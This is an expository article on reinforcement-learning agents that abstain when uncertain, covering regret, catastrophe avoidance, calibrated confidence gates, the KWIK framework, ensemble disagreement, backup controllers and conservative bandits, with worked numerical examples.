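# Reinforcement-learning agents that abstain when uncertain: calibration, caution and failure under wrong assumptions

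## What does it mean for a learning agent to abstain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Most agents always take the action they estimate to be best, even when they have almost no evidence for the estimate. An agent that can abstain uses a fallback instead when its confidence is below some threshold. The fallback may be to do nothing, take a fixed safe action, follow an older policy that people already trust, or ask a mentor, meaning a person or system that can supply the right action but should be consulted sparingly.

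For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels across a town, learn from each trip, and be able to stop at any moment and call its operator. The operator's time is expensive, so the robot is useless if it calls at every kerb, but if it never calls, it will eventually fall down a flight of steps.

### The learning loop and regret

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each time step t, the agent has a state s_t, which summarises its situation (for the robot, its position, battery charge and whatever else the sensors report). A policy π maps that state to an action, a_t = π(s_t). The agent then receives a reward R(s_t, a_t) and a new observation from the environment, which it uses to update its state. The goal is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so a short cut that saves a minute now is a bad choice if it leaves the robot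 on the wrong side of a canal with a flat battery.

A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is one in which actions have no lasting consequences. *A Bandit Framework for Optimal Selection of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) treats it as the special case of reinforcement learning with a single state, which no action can change. Each interaction ends after one decision and one reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with the full problem, in which the state evolves in response to the learner's actions. For example, a robot that chooses each morning between two routes to the same address faces a bandit problem.

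Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, summed over time. In a bandit, the reference policy is usually to play the best action every time, as in *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024). Suppose the north route is on time 90% of the time and the south route 70%. The robot does not know this, and takes the south route on 100 of its first 1,000 mornings while learning which route is better. Its expected regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20 extra late parcels, or 0.02 per morning. If it then sticks to the north route, the total stays at 20 and the average shrinks towards zero. Regret is sublinear when the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, and many guarantees for learning agents take this form.

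The robot found the better route by sending parcels down the worse one. With late parcels, that is a perfectly good way to learn.

### When one mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent's average regret can go to zero even if it makes arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes, as long as the run is long enough to average them out. This guarantee is reassuring only if the agent can recover from every mistake. Standard online learning assumes that it can, because actions are supposed to have no permanent effect on the environment. Reinforcement-learning theory typically assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh each episode. Developers can arrange such conditions in a laboratory, but Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will meet new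 situations outside it.

In this literature, a catastrophe is an error that no later good performance can repair. It need not be large in scale, and Plaut and colleagues give a serious medical error and the crash of a robotic vehicle as examples. Rewards are added across steps, but the chances of avoiding catastrophe have to be multiplied. If each of 1,000 road crossings carries a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the average risk per crossing is only one in a thousand, but the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore score an agent by the product of its per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe, and define its regret as the gap between a mentor's score and its own.

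If an untried action might be fatal, an agent cannot safely find out by taking it. The agent must get the information from another source or avoid the action, and in both cases it must be able to abstain.

### Confidence, coverage and calibration

A confidence gate is a rule that compares an uncertainty estimate with a threshold to decide whether an agent acts or abstains. The rule can be crude. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts when its current state is close to relevant states in which it has already asked the mentor, and otherwise asks again. Research on classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs, has long used a similar device called a "reject option". In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe it as a function that returns either a prediction or a special symbol meaning "rejected".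 A classifier's task can end with a rejection, but an agent's abstention is itself an action with consequences. For example, a robot that halts in the middle of a road may do more harm than if it had driven on.

Many gates use an estimate that has a margin of error. If the robot has crossed 100 wet ramps and slipped on four, its estimated chance of a safe crossing is 0.96. A standard 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed from the data that should contain the true value with 95% probability, runs from about 0.90 to 0.98. A gate that requires at least 0.95 would let the robot cross based on the estimate, but would stop it based on the lower end of the interval.

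Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval does contain the true value. If intervals with a 95% label contain it only 80% of the time, the gate is working from wrong numbers. (Hendrickx and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of cases in which a model gives an answer at all, which is an unrelated quantity.)

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formal condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means the output was right. Among outputs reported with 0.9 confidence, for example, 90% should be right. Lin and colleagues warn that a robot that is right on 90% of its crossings and reports 0.90 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a confidence threshold of 0.95 would never let it move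 and one of 0.85 would never stop it. The ability to tell safe crossings from unsafe ones is separate from calibration. Testing coverage and calibration also takes care, because an agent's own choices determine which data it collects.

All of this requires a structural assumption, which is a premise about the form of the world that the agent does not learn. It might be that certain states behave alike, that outcomes change smoothly with position, or that one quantity grows linearly with another. The interval from 100 ramps, for example, bears on the next ramp only if the ramps are alike. Without any structural assumption, the agent would have no grounds for treating past ramps as evidence about the next one.

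### The threshold for acting

Let a right action earn +1, abstaining 0, and a wrong action −λ, where λ is the number of right actions it takes to make up for one wrong one. If p is the chance that the action is right, acting has an expected reward of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining gives 0. So acting pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Acting pays above | Error rate at break-even | Unbroken successes needed as evidence |
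|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The last column gives the shortest run of successes that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true success rate were only at the threshold. The calculation treats the trials as independent and equally likely to succeed, which is itself a structural assumption.

The penalty λ comes from outside the agent. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train language models with this three-valued reward. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis.

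The rule is much older than language models. Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues (2017), in *SafePredict*, credit Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition with introducing the idea of refusing to predict. In Chow's version, a right label has a penalty of 0, a wrong label 1 and a refusal d, and the system should answer only when its most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − d. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining earns 1 less than a right answer, and an error earns 1 + λ less. Scaling these losses so that an error has a penalty of 1 gives d = 1/(1 + λ), so the threshold 1 − d is again λ/(1 + λ). Chow showed that a threshold of this kind gives the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals.

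*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a refusal cost of 0.2, a probability above 0.88 and one above 0.96 lead to the same decision, so even a poor estimate does no harm if it is on the correct side. But Chow's proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. Kocak and colleagues note that it rarely does, and every agent that learns from data works with estimates that contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that with such errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off.

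The derivation also assumes a single decision with fixed payoffs. If stopping is worth v instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + v)/(1 + λ). At λ = 19, a robot that loses half a point by blocking the pavement (v = −0.5) should therefore act whenever p exceeds 0.925. In a sequence of decisions, the payoffs change from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues note that an irreversible action can rule out later options, so handing control to an operator is worth most before the agent commits itself, such as before the robot enters the tunnel.

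### Why costly errors demand good calibration

An agent that reports confidence just above 0.99 but is right 95% of the time passes the gate at every penalty in the table. At λ = 1, its expected reward per action is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so acting is the right decision despite the inflated confidence. At λ = 19, it breaks even. At λ = 99, its expected reward per action is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, whereas abstaining gives 0. Expected reward changes by 1 + λ for each unit of p, so each percentage point of overconfidence lowers expected reward per action by 0.02 at λ = 1 and by 1.00 at λ = 99.

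Measurements on a working system look much the same. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model adapted to choose from a list of answers and give a probability for each. The paper reports how many of the model's answers cleared various confidence thresholds and how many of those were right. Applying the three-valued reward to these counts gives the last three columns below.

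| Confidence at least | Share acted on | Accuracy | Reward per question, λ = 1 | λ = 19 | λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.63 | −2.70 | −17.50 |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 0.66 | −1.60 | −11.62 |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2.72 |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 0.53 | 0.27 | −0.90 |

At λ = 1 the best gate is at 0.5, as the formula predicts. At λ = 19 only the gate at 0.9 does better than never answering, and at λ = 99 every row does worse. A gate at 0.95 would also do worse at λ = 99, because 0.72% of all the model's answers were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95. Those errors alone would subtract 0.71 per question, more than the remaining answers could add.

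This model is well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, the smallest among the ten highest-ranked models on that leaderboard. The gap ranged from 1.8 points on language tasks to 7.5 on knowledge questions. But even a uniform two-point overstatement would be too large at λ = 99, where an agent that reports 0.99 confidence and is right 97% of the time has an expected value of −2 per action.

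### Needless abstention and confident error

An agent with a gate can fail by abstaining when it should have acted. Under the three-valued reward, this never loses more than 1 per decision. A robot that would cross safely 99.9% of the time, but calls its operator anyway, gives up an expected reward of 0.90 at λ = 99. A confident error, in which the agent passes its own gate and is wrong, loses λ each time. This imbalance is a good reason for caution, but not for abstaining from everything, because small losses add up over thousands of ramps. Hendrickx and colleagues consider a model that rarely predicts to be as inadequate for practical use as one that almost always predicts and is often wrong.

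Confident error has two different causes, and the first is too little data. A robot that has crossed four wet ramps without slipping has a raw success rate of 1.00, which meets any threshold for acting. The remedy is to use a confidence interval that accounts for the small sample, which after four successes still extends down to about 0.40, and then to get more crossings or a mentor's advice.

The other cause is a false structural assumption, which more data of the same kind does not correct. Suppose the robot treats all ramps as alike and has made 10,000 crossings, all on wooden ramps, of which 9,950 went well. Its interval for the chance of a safe crossing is very narrow, roughly 0.993 to 0.996, and clears even the gate for λ = 99. Then it comes to a wet steel ramp, where the true chance is 0.80 and the expected reward for crossing is 0.80 − 0.20 × 99 = −19. Another 10,000 crossings on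 wooden ramps would only narrow the interval around a success rate that does not apply to wet steel. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers. When the true relationship lies outside the set of models the learner can represent, some mistakes remain however much data arrives. For example, a program that draws only straight lines cannot match a curved boundary.

They also discuss rejecting inputs that look too unlike the training data. That would catch the steel ramp if the robot's measure of similarity included material. Otherwise, the ramp would look familiar, and the check would rely on the same false assumption it was meant to guard against.

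SafePredict, a method from Kocak and colleagues, abstains without assuming anything about the data. It tracks the losses of an underlying predictor and refuses more often when they exceed a target, which in the long run holds the error rate on answered cases to that target. This avoids the problem for ordinary errors, but the method must learn the true answer after every round, including the rounds on which it refused. A robot that stopped short of the ramp never learns whether it would have slipped. The guarantee also covers only the long-run error rate, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe along the way.

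## How does an agent work out that it does not know enough to act?

A confidence gate needs an uncertainty estimate to compare with its threshold, and the simplest estimate is a count of past experience. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an agent that keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, all initially marked "unknown". Each time the agent acts, it records the reward and the next state in the matching entry. Once an entry has enough records, the agent marks it "known" and uses the observed frequencies to predict where the action leads.

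Until then, the agent makes the deliberately optimistic assumption that every unknown action yields the largest possible reward, R_max, and leads to a fictitious state that keeps yielding it. The agent then follows the best plan for a model that combines this assumption with what it already knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the plan either stays among known entries and does nearly as well as possible, or leads to an unknown entry that the agent learns about. The agent therefore approaches the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

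A polynomial number of records can still be enormous. The proof requires more than (4NT·R_max/ε)³ records per entry, where N is the number of states, ε is the tolerated error and T is the time a good policy needs before its average reward settles. With N = 10, T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, each entry needs more than 64 billion records.

An R-max agent also seeks out whatever it knows least about. A delivery robot built this way would go down a flight of steps to find out what happens. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no move is irreversible. A cautious agent could use the same table differently, abstaining wherever an entry is marked "unknown".

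### The KWIK protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, took the marking step out of R-max and made it a learning problem in its own right, known as KWIK after the paper's title. The learner has a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that might describe the world, and must predict the output of the true function h\*. The framework assumes that h\* is in H, which is its structural assumption. Each round goes as follows:

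1. The environment presents an input x.
2. The learner either predicts an output or answers "I don't know", written ⊥.
3. A prediction must be within ε of the true value h\*(x). A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner observes the true value, or a noisy version of it. After a prediction, it observes nothing.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of abstentions (⊥) over the whole run must also stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which rules out a learner that avoids errors by never answering. When the learner abstains, it falls back on a mentor, who supplies the answer.

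Both guarantees have to hold for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. An agent's decisions determine where it goes next, so the distribution of its inputs changes whenever its policy does. Much of learning theory assumes that this distribution is fixed.

### A route that regression never tries

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a destination by one of three paths. Each edge of the map has a vector of three features, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with the weights w = [1, 2, 0]. The agent can see the features but not the weights. Each path has four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each, and the paths differ in their remaining edges.

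| Path | Remaining edges | True cost | Regression estimate after one middle trip | Implied by the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | undetermined |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(The paper gives the bottom path's cost as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The dot products yield 14.)

An agent that uses ordinary regression might start with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes four costs of 3 and one of 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations perfectly, and with these weights the middle path has the lowest predicted cost. The agent therefore keeps taking that path forever, observing the same five costs and incurring a total of 13 each time.

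The KWIK learner works out what holds for every weight vector that fits its observations. The observations fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, but don't determine those two weights individually. Since [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], its edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom path must cost 14. The vector [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the vectors already seen. Its cost is the third weight, which the observations leave open, so the learner answers ⊥.

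As in R-max, the agent then assumes the best about the unknown cost, provisionally setting it to zero, and tries the top path. The edge does cost 0, which determines all three weights, and from then on the agent takes the top path at a cost of 12. With d features, every trip on a suboptimal path must reveal a vector linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the agent makes at most d such trips.

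Both agents fitted their data without error. The regression agent went wrong because it relied on one weight vector when many others fitted equally well.

### Keeping every hypothesis that still fits

The same reasoning works for any finite class H if the labels contain no noise. The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far. If all of them give the same output for a new input, the learner predicts that output. If they differ, it abstains, receives the label, and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong.

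Li and colleagues use the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. Suppose the customers are A, B and C, which gives six hypotheses about who is the instigator and who is the peacemaker. On the first night only A comes. Two of the hypotheses imply a fight and four do not, so the learner abstains. There is no fight, so A is not the instigator, and four hypotheses remain. The next night A and B come. The hypothesis with B as instigator and C as peacemaker implies a fight, and the other three do not, so the learner abstains again. This time there is a fight, so only that hypothesis remains, and the learner can predict the outcome on every later night.

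Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner can abstain at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With ten customers the limit is 89, whereas a learner that only memorised guest lists might abstain 1,024 times.

An infinite hypothesis class can be manageable too. Suppose the learner must predict its distance from a hidden beacon on a flat field. One labelled distance restricts the beacon to a circle, and a second, from a different position, leaves at most two possible points. Both points are equally far from any position on the line through the first two positions, so the learner can predict correctly there without knowing which point is right. A third label, from a position off that line, shows which one it is.

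The guarantee holds only if h\* is in H. Otherwise, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this case open, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) studies it.

### When the labels are noisy

One slip on a wet ramp does not rule out a slip rate of 1%, so the learner cannot delete hypotheses after a single observation. The simplest noisy problem is to estimate the unknown probability p that a coin lands heads. The KWIK learner abstains for a fixed number of tosses and then predicts the observed frequency. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that

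B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

tosses are enough to bring the estimate within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 50 × ln 40 ≈ 184.4, so 185 tosses. Extra confidence is cheap, and δ = 0.005 raises the number only to 300. Extra precision is not: ε = 0.01 raises it to 18,445.

In the earlier table of thresholds, 299 successes in a row were enough evidence for a success rate of 0.99, but that test works only if there are no failures. The Hoeffding figure is much larger because it has to hold for every value of p, including values near 0.5, where outcomes vary most.

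Li and colleagues recover R-max's table by running one coin learner for every combination of state, action and next state. With n states and m actions, the number of abstentions grows in proportion to (n²m/ε²) ln(nm/δ). This bound assumes that the agent has to learn each combination separately. The agent needs far fewer abstentions if it can safely assume that some states behave alike.

### The price of never being wrong

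Any KWIK learner can be made to always answer by having it guess wherever it would have abstained, and it will make no more mistakes than it would have made abstentions. But a learner that makes few mistakes can't always be converted into one that rarely abstains and is never wrong. An example is learning a conjunction of n yes-or-no variables, such as "the ramp is safe if it is dry and level and lit". A learner that is allowed to guess can answer "false" whenever it is unsure and find the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions.

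*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives a starker example, in which exactly one of 2^n inputs is positive. If exactly one of 2^20 paving slabs in a square is loose, for instance, a robot that assumes every slab is firm makes one mistake and then knows which slab is loose. A robot that must never make a mistake has to call its operator at each new slab, up to 1,048,575 times, because each answer of "firm" rules out only one slab.

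Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner a budget of k mistakes. With |H| = 1,000,000 and k = 1, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses give each of the two possible answers to each input. If at most 1,000 are in the minority, it predicts the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so there are fewer than 1,000 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake eliminates the whole majority and leaves at most 1,000 hypotheses, which ordinary enumeration can narrow down with at most 999 more abstentions. The total is below 2,000, down from 999,999. Recalculating the threshold for each input lowers the total further, to about √(2|H|), or 1,414.

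For a budget of k mistakes, the bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues relate this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with a broken egg standing for a mistake. With one egg you have to try every floor in turn, but a second lets you skip some.

The budget can be priced with the three-valued reward from the previous section. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 and a mistake loses 1 + λ. For a million hypotheses, the worst case is then:

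| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most | Worst-case loss, λ = 19 | Worst-case loss, λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 300 | 340 | 500 |
| 3 | 126 | 186 | 426 |
| 4 | 79 | 159 | 479 |
| 5 | 60 | 160 | 560 |
| 20 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 |

The last row is majority voting, which halves the version space with every mistake and never needs to abstain. By these bounds, the best budget is four mistakes at λ = 19 and three at λ = 99. A budget of zero is best only when a mistake is about as bad as a million abstentions. That ratio seems far too high for homework help, but no finite number of abstentions is as bad as a catastrophe, so an agent that faces one has to use the zero budget in the top row unless it can make further assumptions.

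Letting the learner guess also requires more feedback, because it has to find out when it guessed wrong. In this model the learner sees the right answer after every round, whereas a KWIK learner sees it only after abstaining. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that the two feedback rules are consistent when no mistakes occur, since a label adds nothing when it confirms a prediction the learner was already certain of.

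Counting hypotheses is also slow when H is large. Sayedi and colleagues avoid it for one useful class of hypotheses. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of a hidden subset of n switches is on. The learner tracks which switches it has not yet settled as in or out of the subset. When the settled switches do not determine the answer and exactly one unsettled switch is on, the learner abstains, and the label then settles that switch. If two or more are on, it predicts that the alarm will sound, and a wrong prediction shows that none of them is in the subset. Each mistake therefore settles at least two switches and each abstention settles one, so a learner that makes M mistakes can abstain at most n − 2M times.

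Li and colleagues asked whether some measure of a class's complexity could yield such bounds in general. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) supplied one for problems with two possible answers. For any class, finite or infinite, and any limit on mistakes, their measure gives the smallest worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions a deterministic learner can achieve, provided the truth is in the class.

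### Distance from past data

A neural network has too many possible weight settings for an agent to list those that fit the data. Agents built on neural networks therefore use substitutes, such as measuring how far a new input is from past inputs.

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) extends the navigation example to noisy costs that are linear in the inputs. The learner computes a matrix Q = (I + DᵀD)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and the rows of D are the inputs on which it has already abstained. For a new input x, the length of the vector Qx measures how little data the learner has in that direction, and it predicts only if this length is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the learner has abstained 20 times on the input [1, 0]. The length for that input is now 1/21, or about 0.048, so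 the learner starts to predict. For [0, 1], a direction in which it has no data, the length is still 1, so it abstains. Walsh and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies the KWIK conditions if the world is linear and the noise is bounded.

Q does not use the outcomes, so the score would still be 0.048 if the 20 observations had fitted a straight line very badly. A distance of this kind measures how much past data bears on an input, given the assumed form of the world, but it cannot show whether that form is right.

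Methods that use neural networks usually measure the distance between internal features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that this distance depends on how an input looks, and a floor can become slippery without looking any different. The robot from the previous section that mistook a steel ramp for a wooden one had the same problem.

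### Disagreement in an ensemble

The other substitute is closer to a version space. The developer trains several networks on the same task, with different random starting weights and often different samples of the data, and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, measures the largest distance between any two networks' predictions of the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold during planning, the method ends the imagined trajectory early and assigns it a large negative reward. This reverses R-max's optimism about the unknown, so the agent's plans avoid it.

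*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the link to version spaces explicit by analysing a variant that measures the greatest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies a similar idea to policies. Its method keeps the policies whose estimated performance is close to the best and abstains where they disagree with the best one.

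If all the hypotheses in a version space agree on a prediction, it must be correct as long as the truth is in the class, because the version space contains every hypothesis that fits the data. Agreement within an ensemble doesn't give this guarantee, because an ensemble contains only a few networks produced by one training procedure. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyzes ensembles of linear models that start from random weights with standard deviation α and train until they fit noise-free data exactly. The variance of their predictions at an input x is α²‖P_N x‖², where P_N x is the part of x outside the span of the data.

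In the navigation example, after one trip on the middle path, this part is zero for [0, 1, 1], and the ensemble members rightly agree that the edge costs 2. For [0, 0, 1] its squared length is 1/2, and the members rightly disagree. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.71 with α = 1 and 0.007 with α = 0.01, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 would abstain in the first case and act in the second, although the data are identical. Disagreement here correctly shows which inputs have costs that the data don't determine, but its size depends on α, which the developer chose. *UNIQ* (2026) also notes that the scale of the spread varies from task to task, and calibrates it for that reason.

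Disagreement can almost vanish while the uncertainty remains. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where a hidden coin flip determines the likely answer and the data contain no information about the flip. Disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 on the same scale. Training had pushed every network towards the same forecast of even odds. A gate based on the forecast would still stop the agent, but one based only on disagreement would let it act.

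Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement between three networks tracked their prediction errors on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The networks predicted how the scene would change, and the test compared the spread of their predictions with the error in the block's position. Disagreement ranked the errors fairly well one step ahead under familiar conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none). The correlation dropped to 0.22 by the fifteenth step when the networks had to build on their own predictions, as they do in planning. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit with five networks, although it measured error in internal features. The correlation was 0.678 for behaviour like that in the task and 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero, for random behaviour.

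Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery. The error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its former level, but disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

The cause was that none of the three networks used the block's motion. Each received three consecutive frames, enough to infer how the block was sliding. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all trace of motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. In the training data, the friction never varied and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the networks could predict well without using motion.

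The experiment covers one simulated task, and its three networks had only about 5% as much training as the published model they were based on. But the published model ignored motion in the same way. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because networks that all ignore the same evidence will not make different predictions in response to it. Comparing each prediction with the frame that followed did reveal the slippery floor, as the difference between them grew to 2.08 times its normal size, but the robot can make this comparison only after it has moved.

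## What does the agent do instead, and what does caution cost?

When a confidence gate rejects an action, the agent still has to do something at that time step. Each fallback works only under certain conditions, and those conditions may not hold in the unusual situations that make the agent uncertain.

| Fallback | Works only if | How it could fail for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | the agent can safely stay where it is | It stops on a level crossing |
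| Fixed safe action | one action is safe wherever the gate might reject the others | It always reverses, and there is a cyclist behind it |
| Trusted older policy | the policy still works as well as it used to | Its usual route now crosses a building site |
| Verified backup controller | the world matches the model in the proof, and the controller takes over in time | The proof assumes dry ground, and it is raining |

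A mentor can judge each situation afresh, but has to be reachable and costs something each time.

Engineers use verified backup controllers because they can prove things about a simple controller that they can't prove about a large neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee and a simple safe one. The proof covers a limited region of states from which the safe controller can bring the system back to normal, so the monitor has to switch before the system leaves that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of this region limits how freely the learned controller can act. For example, if engineers can prove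 a robot safe only below walking pace, it has to stay below that speed.

A fallback can keep a vehicle safe but still prevent it from finishing its journey, for example by stopping it so often that its battery runs out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety filters mostly check for hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. It adds a check on whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget.

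### Braking in time

A car at speed keeps moving if it takes no action, so it needs an active fallback such as braking. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes an early example, in which a simulated car approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second. Four times a second, the car chooses whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other cars.

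An ensemble of ten networks estimates the future reward of each action. The gate divides the standard deviation of the ten estimates by their mean and rejects any action whose ratio exceeds 0.2. Hoel and colleagues chose this threshold from ordinary test drives, where the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and was below 0.15 in 99% of cases. If the gate rejects every action, the car gives way, braking at up to 10 m/s², twice its normal limit.

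In 100 test episodes similar to those in training, the car had occasional collisions without the gate and none with it. Hoel and colleagues then raised the other cars' speed from the 8 to 12 m/s used in training to as much as 20 m/s. Without the gate, the car tried to cross ahead of fast-approaching vehicles and was hit. The gate prevented most of these collisions.

The fallback works only if the gate triggers it early enough. From 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 metres to stop, and it travels another 2.5 metres between decisions. If the gate first rejects every action 4 metres before the crossing, the car will enter the crossing anyway. The gate helped because the networks' disagreement rose early enough: in one of the ungated collisions, it had risen while there was still room to stop, but the car braked too late.

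Developers can also train a separate monitor to give an earlier warning. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, trained one on past runs labelled as safe or unsafe. It predicted violations about halfway through a run, before they occurred. The paper discusses several rules for triggering the fallback, because an earlier alarm leaves more time to act but is more likely to be false.

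### A budget for experiments

Abstaining also has a drawback when it goes well, since an agent that always uses its fallback never learns whether something else is better. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies how much an agent can experiment without ever doing much worse than its fallback. Its example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

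The fallback is a default action with an expected reward of μ₀ per round, and α is the fraction of it that the agent may lose. If μ(s) is the expected reward of the agent's choice in round s, then after every round t it must be true that

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget. Suppose μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and there are 100 rounds. The default would earn 50, and the agent must earn at least 0.9 × 50 = 45. In the worst case an experiment earns nothing, 0.5 less than the default, so the agent can run at most 5/0.5 = 10 such experiments.

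The agent cannot run all ten experiments at the start, because the constraint applies after every round. A default round adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget, and a worthless experiment removes 0.45. Nine default rounds therefore add enough to cover one experiment, and the agent can run the first in round 10.

The agent does not know the expected rewards of the alternatives, so it has to estimate its budget. In each round, Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, first picks a candidate action, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. This is an optimistic choice, like those of R-max. The method then calculates what the budget would be if every alternative were only as good as the lower end of its confidence interval. If that budget is not negative, the agent takes the candidate action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

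This slows the agent down at the start. Suppose there are four alternatives, and the agent has seen one of them earn 0.6 on average. The simplest interval in the paper extends √(2 ln(4s³/δ)/s) either side of the average after s trials. With δ = 0.0001, its lower end stays at zero for the first 141 trials. Until then the agent must count the action as earning nothing, although it is better than the default, so the agent cannot try it a 142nd time before round 1,420. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter interval that works better in practice.

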